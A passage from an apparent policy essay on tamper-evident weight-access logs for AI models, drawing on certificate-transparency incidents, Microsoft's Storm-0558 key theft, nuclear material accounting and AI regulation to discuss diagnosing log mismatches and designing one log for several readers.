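If the entry's hash differs from the logged hash in exactly one bit, that is strong evidence that nobody edited the entry. An edit would produce an unrelated hash, and the chance that such a hash differs from the logged one in exactly one bit is 256 in 2^256, or 1 in 2^248. The test doesn't show why the bit flipped. In theory, an operator could flip one deliberately, but it would gain little, because the same test would still confirm the original text.

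DigiCert couldn't repair the log because it would have needed to find an entry that produced the wrong hash, which is as hard as breaking the hash function. In a message to the mailing list where operators discuss such incidents, Andrew Ayer contrasted this with an earlier fault in a log called Nimbus 2018, whose operator could correct the entries it was sending out to match the signed checkpoints. In Yeti 2022, the signed checkpoints themselves were computed from the wrong hash.

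Chrome retired the log. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, stressed that no evidence showed DigiCert was at fault, and gave hardware faults or cosmic rays as possible causes. Chrome did not count any promise to include a certificate that the log made from 21 July 2021 onward. It still counted older promises if the certificate also had one from a log that Chrome had not retired, so websites with existing certificates generally had to do nothing. An innocent fault led to the most severe response because Chrome can't distinguish intentional violations from accidental ones, and its published rules therefore treat serious violations of either kind as equally severe.

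Only somebody with the entries could have made this diagnosis. The witnesses of a weight-access log don't have them, so the holder of the off-site copy should regularly recompute the root and compare it with each cosigned checkpoint.

Innocent explanations should be tested too. When a log run by the certificate company Sectigo stopped returning some entries in spring 2026, its staff thought a recent outage had probably damaged a database index, so they rebuilt it. According to Stradling (2026), in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair*, the new index also showed signs of corruption by 13 April, and the team began to suspect the machine. The errors stopped when they moved the log to another machine. Faulty hardware would produce this pattern. An intruder's edits would be more likely to affect the entries the intruder wanted to hide, and moving the log would not stop them.

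A log's timestamps can also be wrong by accident. *Oak 2022* (Gable 2022) reports that a Let's Encrypt log was serving a few entries with timestamps days or weeks later than those around them. The team traced the errors to a database migration the previous December. In a weight-access log, a regulator could easily mistake the same pattern for falsified dates. The cosignatures would still show that each entry existed by a certain day.

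### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In 2023 Microsoft found valid signatures that its own systems had not made. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, reports that in May and June Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to China, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group got in with forged tokens, the credentials that show a user has signed in. The tokens were signed with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021.

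The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, through an alarm it had written for unusual mailbox access. The alarm used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers on a premium plan. Microsoft's staff at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised individual devices. Ten days later they discovered that the tokens the intruders used had not come from Microsoft's identity system. This was a case of outside evidence with no matching log entry. Microsoft's explanation, a stolen key, turned out to be right, though a suspicious reader might have concluded that Microsoft had issued the tokens secretly.

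Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider took the key when it was created and that an attacker had a quantum computer. Nine months later it still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. It found no evidence of a malicious insider.

Microsoft's public explanation was more confident. On 6 September 2023, its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* announced that the technical investigation was complete. The post said that a system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, which contained the key. Staff moved the crash dump to a less protected network, and the intruders probably took it using an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

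Microsoft had not found any such snapshot. It realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate and told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November. It corrected the post only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans and eight days before the date on the Board's report. The corrected post still includes the theory that an operational error let the key out, but only as a leading hypothesis.

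The Board says Microsoft cooperated fully and does not accuse it of deliberate deception, but it lists the slow correction among its reasons for judging the company's security culture inadequate. The same incident can therefore involve both an intrusion and a misleading company account, so a regulator who has confirmed a break-in should keep checking what the developer says about it.

A log of access to the key might not have revealed the cause. If the snapshot theory is right, nobody knew that the file contained the key, so moving the file would not have been recorded as a key access. The same could happen with weights, because a server that has loaded them may save some of them when it crashes. A weight-access log should therefore cover memory snapshots.

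### Evidence that would decide the hard cases

An intruder who uses an employee's credentials leaves an entry that names an innocent person. Storm-0558 did something like this in 2021, when it captured a Microsoft engineer's authentication token and used it to act as that engineer on the company's network. Microsoft believes the engineer's device was already compromised when the engineer joined through an acquisition. A physical security key doesn't prevent this, because the system issues the token after the employee has touched the key. The best evidence is on the employee's computer, where investigators should look for malicious software and establish whether it was there before the access, since a dishonest employee might infect his own machine afterwards as an alibi. They should also check whether anyone used the same token from two places at once. If they find neither, and the request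 was signed with a key that can't leave the employee's device, the employee becomes the main suspect.

A log administrator bribed by an outsider is both an insider and the intruder's accomplice. The record of changes to the log's filters should identify his account, but not who was paying him. Kent notes that criminals may influence an authority's staff through extortion or physical threats, and an administrator who acted out of fear would leave the same technical traces as one who acted for money. Payments, messages and any attempt to report the threat would distinguish the two. To decide whether the developer was involved, investigators need to know whether his managers knew of the change or gained from it. If the access benefited only the outsider, that suggests the managers didn't know.

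A developer that left the 3 March transfer out of its log may claim it was hacked. A real intrusion should leave evidence that the developer didn't create, for example in the host's records or on the intruder's own equipment. In the Microsoft case, American authorities used a legal order to get a disk image of a server that the attackers had rented from a hosting company. A comparable image would strongly support the developer's claim. The developer must also explain how an intrusion led to this particular omission. An intruder could have switched off the logging, but the developer would not normally be paying the data center that stores the intruder's copy.

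A developer should record the discovery of any intrusion in the witnessed log on the day its staff find it, so that the cosignatures establish the date. If it first mentions an intrusion in June, after the regulator has asked about 3 March, its claim is much less credible. If the evidence remains inconclusive, the regulator can't conclude that the developer lied, but can still hold it responsible for failing to keep the complete record it had promised, whoever caused the omission.

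The hardest case is when a developer's own government has ordered it to hand over a copy of the weights and keep quiet. The order is the deciding evidence, but only the developer and its government may have it. Since each field of a log entry has its own hash, the developer could log the new copy and refuse to reveal where it went. The regulator would then see the number of copies rise from three to four and know that something was being withheld. If the order forbids logging the copy, the log will be false, and evidence will have to come from abroad or from a whistleblower. A regulator from the same government can't be the only judge of this case.

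If investigators suspect a hardware error, they should compare the damaged log with the off-site copy, try the one-bit test, and see whether the damage returns on the same machine. They should also take custody of the suspect disk or memory, because otherwise they have only the developer's word that it was faulty.

### Where Kent's equivalence holds

Kent writes that a compromised certificate authority (CA) "is almost equivalent to a malicious CA". This is true for the people who rely on it. A browser that accepts a bogus certificate exposes its user to the same fraud whether a thief or the CA's director had it issued. Similarly, a partner who believes there are three copies of the weights is equally mistaken whether an intruder or management removed the log entry for a fourth. Neither the user nor the partner can safely wait to learn who was responsible before they stop relying on the record.

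The equivalence does not extend to remedies, as Kent's own analysis shows. He expects an honest authority that discovers a compromise to work with the website's owner to fix it, whereas a malicious one may delay and make excuses. Even an honest authority may be unable to help. A bogus certificate can direct browsers to the thief's own server to check whether it is still valid. It may also share its serial number with a genuine certificate, so that revoking one would revoke both. An honest developer may similarly be unable to retrieve a stolen copy, but it can give investigators its disks, its passwords and access to its staff. A dishonest developer that led the investigation would control the evidence against itself.

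Penalties should also depend on the cause. A developer that was broken into may have been careless, but one that concealed a transfer has deceived the people who relied on it. The decision to stop relying on a log can be separate from the decision about blame. Chrome stopped relying on DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log within three weeks, without accusing DigiCert of anything.

### What to do before anyone knows the cause

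The regulator can take the following steps whichever cause turns out to be the right one:

1. Ask the witnesses, the host, any partners and the holder of the off-site copy to preserve their records. The request needs no accusation.
2. Repeat the failed check with different software, on a machine that the developer doesn't control.
3. Have the key holder stop releasing keys for new copies, and tell the developer at the same time.
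4. Stop relying on entries after the last checkpoint that still verifies. Earlier entries remain reliable as evidence of what the developer wrote.
5. Replace the log's signing key and any decryption keys at risk, and watch for anyone who uses the old ones.
6. Open a new log that begins with the last good checkpoint, and preserve the old one.

Checking the monitoring itself for faults is easy to neglect, but without that check, a bug in the regulator's software could stop an honest developer's work. According to a presentation on transparency.dev about Chrome's monitoring, Chrome's engineers aim to respond to an incident within 24 hours, and they check for problems with the monitoring as well as with the log.

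Replacing a key can also produce evidence. After Microsoft invalidated the stolen key, nobody had a legitimate reason to sign anything with it, so any signature made with it had to come from the intruders. They kept trying to use it, which helped Microsoft work out how far their access had reached. Attempts to use an old key for the weights could expose intruders in a similar way.

The last step differs from practice in certificate logs. Google Chrome encourages operators to shut down a retired log and securely delete its signing key, because browsers no longer need it. A retired weight-access log is evidence, so the developer must not be able to delete it.

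While the new log is being prepared, the developer should halt new weight accesses rather than let them go unrecorded. DigiCert faced a comparable choice in April 2025, when another of its logs couldn't keep up with its traffic. *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues* (Blevins, 2025) shows that the company refused new entries for about three days so that it could process those it had already accepted. It also quotes Chrome's policy, which encourages operators to put accepted entries ahead of new submissions. For a developer, such a halt may mean that a server that crashes can't reload the model, so the emergency key-release procedure should cover that case.

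When a witness sees a consistency proof fail and the cause is unknown, it should automatically report the mismatch to the regulator first. The developer should accept this rule in advance, so that a report implies no suspicion. The developer should hear within hours, as soon as the holders of evidence confirm that they are preserving it. This delay gives an intruder a little more time, but that is much less dangerous than warning a developer that may be guilty. If the mismatch might involve an order from the regulator's own government, a second regulator abroad should receive the same report.

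The regulator should speak to someone at the company who neither runs the log nor handles the weights, such as a designated board member, because the security team may include the culprit. If the developer finds the mismatch itself, it should tell the regulator without waiting for an explanation. Microsoft delayed contacting CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, until it could confirm more details, and in the end CISA contacted Microsoft.

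Public statements should separate findings from guesses. Microsoft's September post would have been better if it had said, "We have no logs of the theft, and this is one of the explanations we are testing." The developer should put each statement and correction into the witnessed log so that readers can see when its account changed. The developer should also have a chance to reply before anyone punishes it. Under Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, the Chrome team considers a log operator's response along with the other evidence, and operators must keep the public mailing list informed of what they find and do.

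### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Developers therefore don't have to report a thief who copies a model and hides it, or an unexplained mismatch, under this law.

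The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and may not misstate how they follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a company whose first explanation proves wrong, but the law sets no deadline for correcting a public explanation the company knows is wrong.

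SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company, and the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. The law doesn't mention weight-access logs or require outside audits, but if a large developer promised a witnessed log in its framework, the state could enforce that promise.

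New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's law, but it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations. Illinois' SB 315 adds a check on the developer's word by requiring audits. How well an audit could resolve a mismatch will depend on whether the auditors can see the host's and witnesses' records as well as the developer's.

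The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences such as answering a demand with incorrect or misleading information. The Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, but these record how a system operates, not who opened a model's weights.

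The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to send an initial report within five days of becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the theft of weights. They also promise to report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to send a final report within 60 days after that. This timetable suits an unexplained mismatch because a company can report what it knows while still testing hypotheses.

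The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too, so no regulator can penalise a company for breaking its promise of outside scrutiny.

The EU code also comes closest to requiring a custody record. Its security measures include an internal registry of every device and location where the weights are stored, alerts when somebody copies them to a device that the company doesn't manage, and a review at least every six months of who may access them. Companies that follow the code are supposed to state which threats their security is meant to stop, including outsiders and insiders, but the code doesn't list the company itself as a threat or require outside witnesses for the registry.

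## Whether one log can serve all three purposes

A developer worries about intruders and insiders, and its regulator worries about the developer. It would be cheapest to satisfy everyone with a single log, designed against whichever party is hardest to catch. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. The developer can do anything to the log that an intruder or an insider can, and more.
2. A log that exposes the strongest party therefore exposes the weaker ones too.
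3. So it is enough to design the log against the developer.

The first step is true, since an intruder or a dishonest administrator usually gains only some of the developer's powers over the log. The conclusion also follows for tampering. If six of eight independent witnesses must cosign each checkpoint, the developer can't rewrite entry 480 unnoticed, and neither can an intruder who seizes its server or a bribed administrator. Witnesses chosen to constrain the developer therefore work against all three, provided an intruder can't break into several of them at once.

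### Theft inside a true total

The argument fails for an insider who does not need to tamper with the log. Suppose cluster B loads a model 150 times in June, and during one of those loads a researcher copies the weights for a competitor. The log has 150 entries and the cloud host's records show 150 loads. The regulator compares them and finds nothing wrong, because nobody has falsified anything. The regulator might notice the theft if the weights left over a link that the host meters, but the researcher could carry them out on a disk.

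A defence against a powerful attacker usually covers weaker ones only if they all have the same goal. The developer may load its own model whenever it likes, but it does wrong if it misstates what happened to the weights. People designing a log only to catch the developer therefore have little reason to include why anyone loaded the model or who approved it. A reviewer needs both facts to recognise the researcher's theft.

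According to Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security*, some governments have made the same mistake with nuclear material by assuming that accounts good enough for international inspectors will also reveal theft. Inspectors are looking for a state that diverts enough material for a bomb, and they measure timely detection in months. A plant's security staff want to detect the loss of a few grams much sooner. Inspectors may treat an entire site as one accounting area to reduce sampling, whereas security staff prefer many small areas, each with one person responsible, so that they can trace a loss.

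Matthew Bunn wrote for Harvard's Belfer Center in 2015 that it matters little to inspectors if workers leave potential bomb material on a table overnight, and that inspectors don't check how many people may enter the vault. The theft at the Luch plant, carried out in 20 to 25 removals over five months, stayed within an accepted total, according to an IAEA presentation.

For model weights, the regulator needs a count of copies at each site, the equivalent of a whole-site account, while the reviewer needs a record of every load. Their needs differ less in urgency than in the nuclear case. Nuclear inspectors can allow months only because a state needs time to turn its material into bomb parts. A stolen or undeclared copy of a model can run almost immediately, so the regulator also needs information promptly.

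Larsen and colleagues conclude that a system built to catch thieves will supply most of what a state needs to report to inspectors, but that one built only for inspectors usually won't catch thieves. This suggests that a developer should start with the detailed log it needs to catch insiders, then add witnesses it can't control and comparisons with outside records.

### Conflicts between the purposes

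Entries detailed enough to expose an insider would also show an intruder where the weights are and whose credentials to steal. Even public logs reveal more than their users expect. Hicks reports that people can mine certificate logs for usernames, email addresses, business relationships and unreleased products. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Series No. 25-G*, a guide to protecting nuclear material from insiders, advises plants to restrict detailed information about quantities and locations to those who need it. It also advises that accounting staff and physical security staff should not enter each other's systems without the other department's permission. A developer could apply the same rule to the people who read the log and the people who guard the clusters.

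The regulator and the security team also want different things from the log's definitions. The regulator wants "access" to mean the same in December as in January, so that the two months are comparable. The security team may want to add a field as soon as it learns of a new method of theft. The developer can satisfy both by dividing each entry into two parts, one whose format changes only with the regulator's consent and one whose format the security team may change freely. The entry's hash should cover both parts.

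A developer will also sometimes want to change which fields a reader can see. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026), a company's paper on recording the actions of AI agents, describes a way to do this without disturbing old entries. The system hashes the complete record before it removes anything, so the hash stays the same whatever the company later decides to disclose. Only a few private pilots use the system, but this property depends on the order of the steps, not on scale.

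Oswal also warns that someone could accidentally widen disclosure by reclassifying a single field, which could send the subject line of every email to a permanent log without any error message. The remedy is a limit, set by the customer, that can only reduce what leaves the customer's machines. In a weight-access log, such a limit would work well for partners and internal reviewers but badly for the regulator, because a dishonest developer would want to reduce what the regulator sees. Hicks similarly notes that an operator can use a step meant to remove confidential information to hide something else. The regulator should therefore have to approve any change that reduces what he sees.

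Alerts also can't all go to the same place, because the developer should be the first to learn of an intrusion but the last to learn that it is suspected of a misstatement. The log's software can route most alerts by type. An access without an approval should alert the security team, while a failed consistency proof or an outside record with no matching log entry should alert the regulator.

Telling only the regulator about a theft would achieve little, since the regulator can't suspend the researcher's account. Larsen and colleagues note that the IAEA likewise only has to report what it finds and doesn't respond to a loss. But telling only the developer is risky even if the developer is honest. Bunn describes a British reprocessing plant, THORP, where the accounts showed in 2005 that plutonium was missing. The operators insisted for months that the accounting system must be at fault, while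 the shortfall grew. In fact, acid containing 160 kilograms of plutonium had been leaking into a basement cell. Nobody had stolen it, but the same delay would have given a thief months to act. If the security team hasn't explained an unapproved access within, say, a week, the alarm should go to the regulator too.

Publishing checkpoints often takes little effort and helps against both intruders and a dishonest developer, so the three purposes don't conflict there. Adding readers is more dangerous. If each reader has a 2% chance per year of losing what they can read to a thief, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five readers and 33% with 20. Limiting what each reader can see doesn't change these chances, but it makes each loss less harmful.

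### One entry and its readers

One log can therefore serve several readers if each sees only part of it. A single log also makes it harder for the developer to deceive the regulator, because the developer's own security team relies on the same entries. If the developer leaves out a transfer, the team's software may report terabytes leaving with no logged approval, and management then has to tell more people about the omission. The IAEA guide likewise recommends that a plant design one accounting system to meet both its duties to inspectors and its own security aims.

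Suppose that the developer sends a copy of model M to a cloud company that will serve it to customers. The developer logs the request beforehand, and when the copy arrives it writes a second entry, number 20,655:

| Field | Content | Who supplies it | Internal reviewer | Partner | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Machine 7, event 3,318 | Sending machine | Reads | Hash only | Reads |
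| Time | 6 March, 09:30 | Sending machine | Reads | Reads | Reads |
| Account | Service account transfer-2 | Identity system | Reads | Hash only | Hash only |
| Person | Employee 131 | Identity system | Reads | Hash only | Hash only |
| Purpose | Serve model M under contract 12 | Employee 131 | Reads | Reads | Reads |
| Approver | Employee 95, with signature | Employee 95 | Reads | Hash only | Hash only |
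| File fingerprint | Hashes of the 20 weight files | Storage system | Reads | Reads | Reads |
| Destination | The partner's Dublin site | Network | Sees whether it matches the approval | Reads | Reads |
| Receiver's signature | Signature on the fingerprint, size and time | Partner | Sees whether it is valid | Reads | Reads |
| Copies after the event | 3, at 3 sites | Custody record | Hash only | Hash only | Reads |
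| Definition of access | Version 1 | Agreed with the regulator | Reads | Reads | Reads |

The witnesses see none of these fields. A reader marked "hash only" can't read the field unless the developer later reveals it. The regulator doesn't need employees' names for routine checks but can demand them for a particular entry.

The "who supplies it" column shows how far to trust each field. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, similarly distinguishes records whose content an agent determined from records whose content somebody else determined. The system that signs each record labels it according to which party was logged in, so an agent can't present its own claim as somebody else's by writing a different label into the text. In entry 20,655, the purpose is only employee 131's claim. The partner's signature is much stronger evidence against the developer, because the developer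 can't forge it.

The reviewer can judge the transfer without learning where the copy went. Oswal's system similarly gives the software that authorises a payment only one fact about the payee, which is whether it is on an approved list. Hiding only part of a value is harder to get right. An early version of the system was meant to strip identifiers from file paths, but it left "patient-record-778812" intact because its filter caught only segments that were entirely numbers or in standard identifier formats. The developers fixed this by dropping the last part of the path. A developer that wants to hide site names should leave out the whole field, since a shortened name may still give the site away.

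Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In a test with planted failures, *Agent Flight Recorder* compared searching plain text logs with searching by field. In a search for the safety check applied to one dangerous command, the text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while the field search returned just the correct one. A prototype by Ojewale and colleagues records the details of each event as free text and treats confidentiality as out of scope. In a weight-access log, free text would be hard to match with approvals, and employees might type secrets into it.

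*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on preventing secret tampering with models, recommends checking periodically that the model in service has the same hash as the approved version, and the log's file fingerprint allows this check. The purpose field should cite the exact version of the approval, as records do in *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' actions against signed authorisations. Otherwise, somebody could widen approval 311 after a theft and make the entry look proper.

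### Reading without the developer's help

With hashes alone, the developer has to reveal each hidden field when the regulator asks for it, so the developer can stall and also learns which entries interest the regulator. Agent Flight Recorder has the same weakness, although it encrypts events rather than only hashing them. Its operator gives an auditor the keys to the events under investigation, perhaps three in a thousand. The system derives the event keys in each batch from a single batch key, so anyone who obtains that key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

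*Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes VAMS, a system for auditing requests for personal data, such as police requests for phone records or researchers' requests for medical records. Before getting the data, the requester must add an entry to a log. Anyone can see that the entry exists, but only the auditors and the person whose data it concerns can read its private contents, because the requester encrypts them with those parties' public keys. Auditors report any entry they can't decrypt as invalid.

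VAMS also lets people find their own entries without revealing them to others. Each entry carries a label that the requester computes from two secret identifiers and a counter. A person who knows both identifiers computes the label for counter 1, then 2, then 3, until one isn't in the log. The labels look unrelated to anyone else. The prototype built on Trillian can also prove that a label is absent, so the log's operator can't hide an entry by denying that it exists.

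A weight-access log could use both techniques. When the developer writes an entry, it would encrypt the regulator's fields to the regulator, who could then read them without revealing which ones matter to him. Each partner would share a secret with the developer and use it to find the entries about its own copies. A partner that has received three copies but finds only two entries can complain to the regulator immediately. Speed is not an obstacle, since the Trillian prototype handled 102 requests a second on small rented machines, and a weight-access log may gain only a few entries a minute.

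This makes the regulator's decryption key a target, because anyone who steals it can read every entry encrypted to it. The regulator should replace the key regularly, perhaps every month, and keep the old keys offline. VAMS also assumes that the party requesting data and the party holding it don't collude, since together they could bypass the log. That assumption is reasonable when a researcher requests weights from the developer's storage system. It fails when the developer itself is the suspect, because the developer is then both parties, so the regulator still needs outside records.

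Employees could use the same kind of labels to find every access made in their name. An honest employee would quickly recognise a load that he didn't make, which could reveal an intruder with stolen credentials. An employee who was stealing weights would learn nothing new, provided that the log doesn't show him the alarms. In *Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design*, Zieglmeier and Pretschner (2023) proposed similarly that employees should be able to see every use their employer makes of their data. Students who worked with such tools for three months in a simulated software company unanimously thought the tools would improve a workplace, but this is limited evidence about employees whose jobs may depend on the records.

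### When three records are better

The alternative is to keep a machine-level log for the security team, an access log for the reviewers and a custody log for the regulator. An intruder who broke into the regulator's systems would then find only counts of copies, and each group could change its own definitions. But separate records of the same events tend to diverge. Oswal's company kept a second copy of its disclosure rules in its Python software, and the two drifted apart. Such drift is hard to notice because each program correctly follows its own rules. A developer with three logs would have the same problem, and a dishonest one could blame drift for a transfer missing from the regulator's log.

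A developer that keeps separate logs should give each event the same number in all of them and use the same random value each time it hashes the same field of that event. The regulator can then check that the hash of the destination in the security team's log matches the one in the regulator's log, without reading anything else in the team's log. This would expose two different accounts of one transfer, but not a transfer that the developer left out of all three logs.

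Separate logs make sense when the events differ. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, for example, uses a separate tree for a model's answers, since a busy model might give millions a day, which would make a few thousand weight accesses hard to find. Notes on internal investigations also belong outside the weight-access log. Investigators may write less if they expect the regulator to read every draft, and Hicks lists avoiding record-keeping among the ways organisations escape blame. The developer can put a hash of the notes into the weight-access log, which fixes their contents and date without disclosing them.

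Separate logs are also better when a reader should not hold even encrypted details. Under an agreement between rival states, each would expect the other to store any encrypted entries it received and try to break the encryption or steal the keys later. The two governments could exchange a custody log containing only the number of copies at each declared site, and let inspectors read the detailed entries in a guarded room at the developer's premises. The inspectors would compare the hashes there with a cosigned checkpoint they had brought, so the developer couldn't prepare a special version of the log for their visit.
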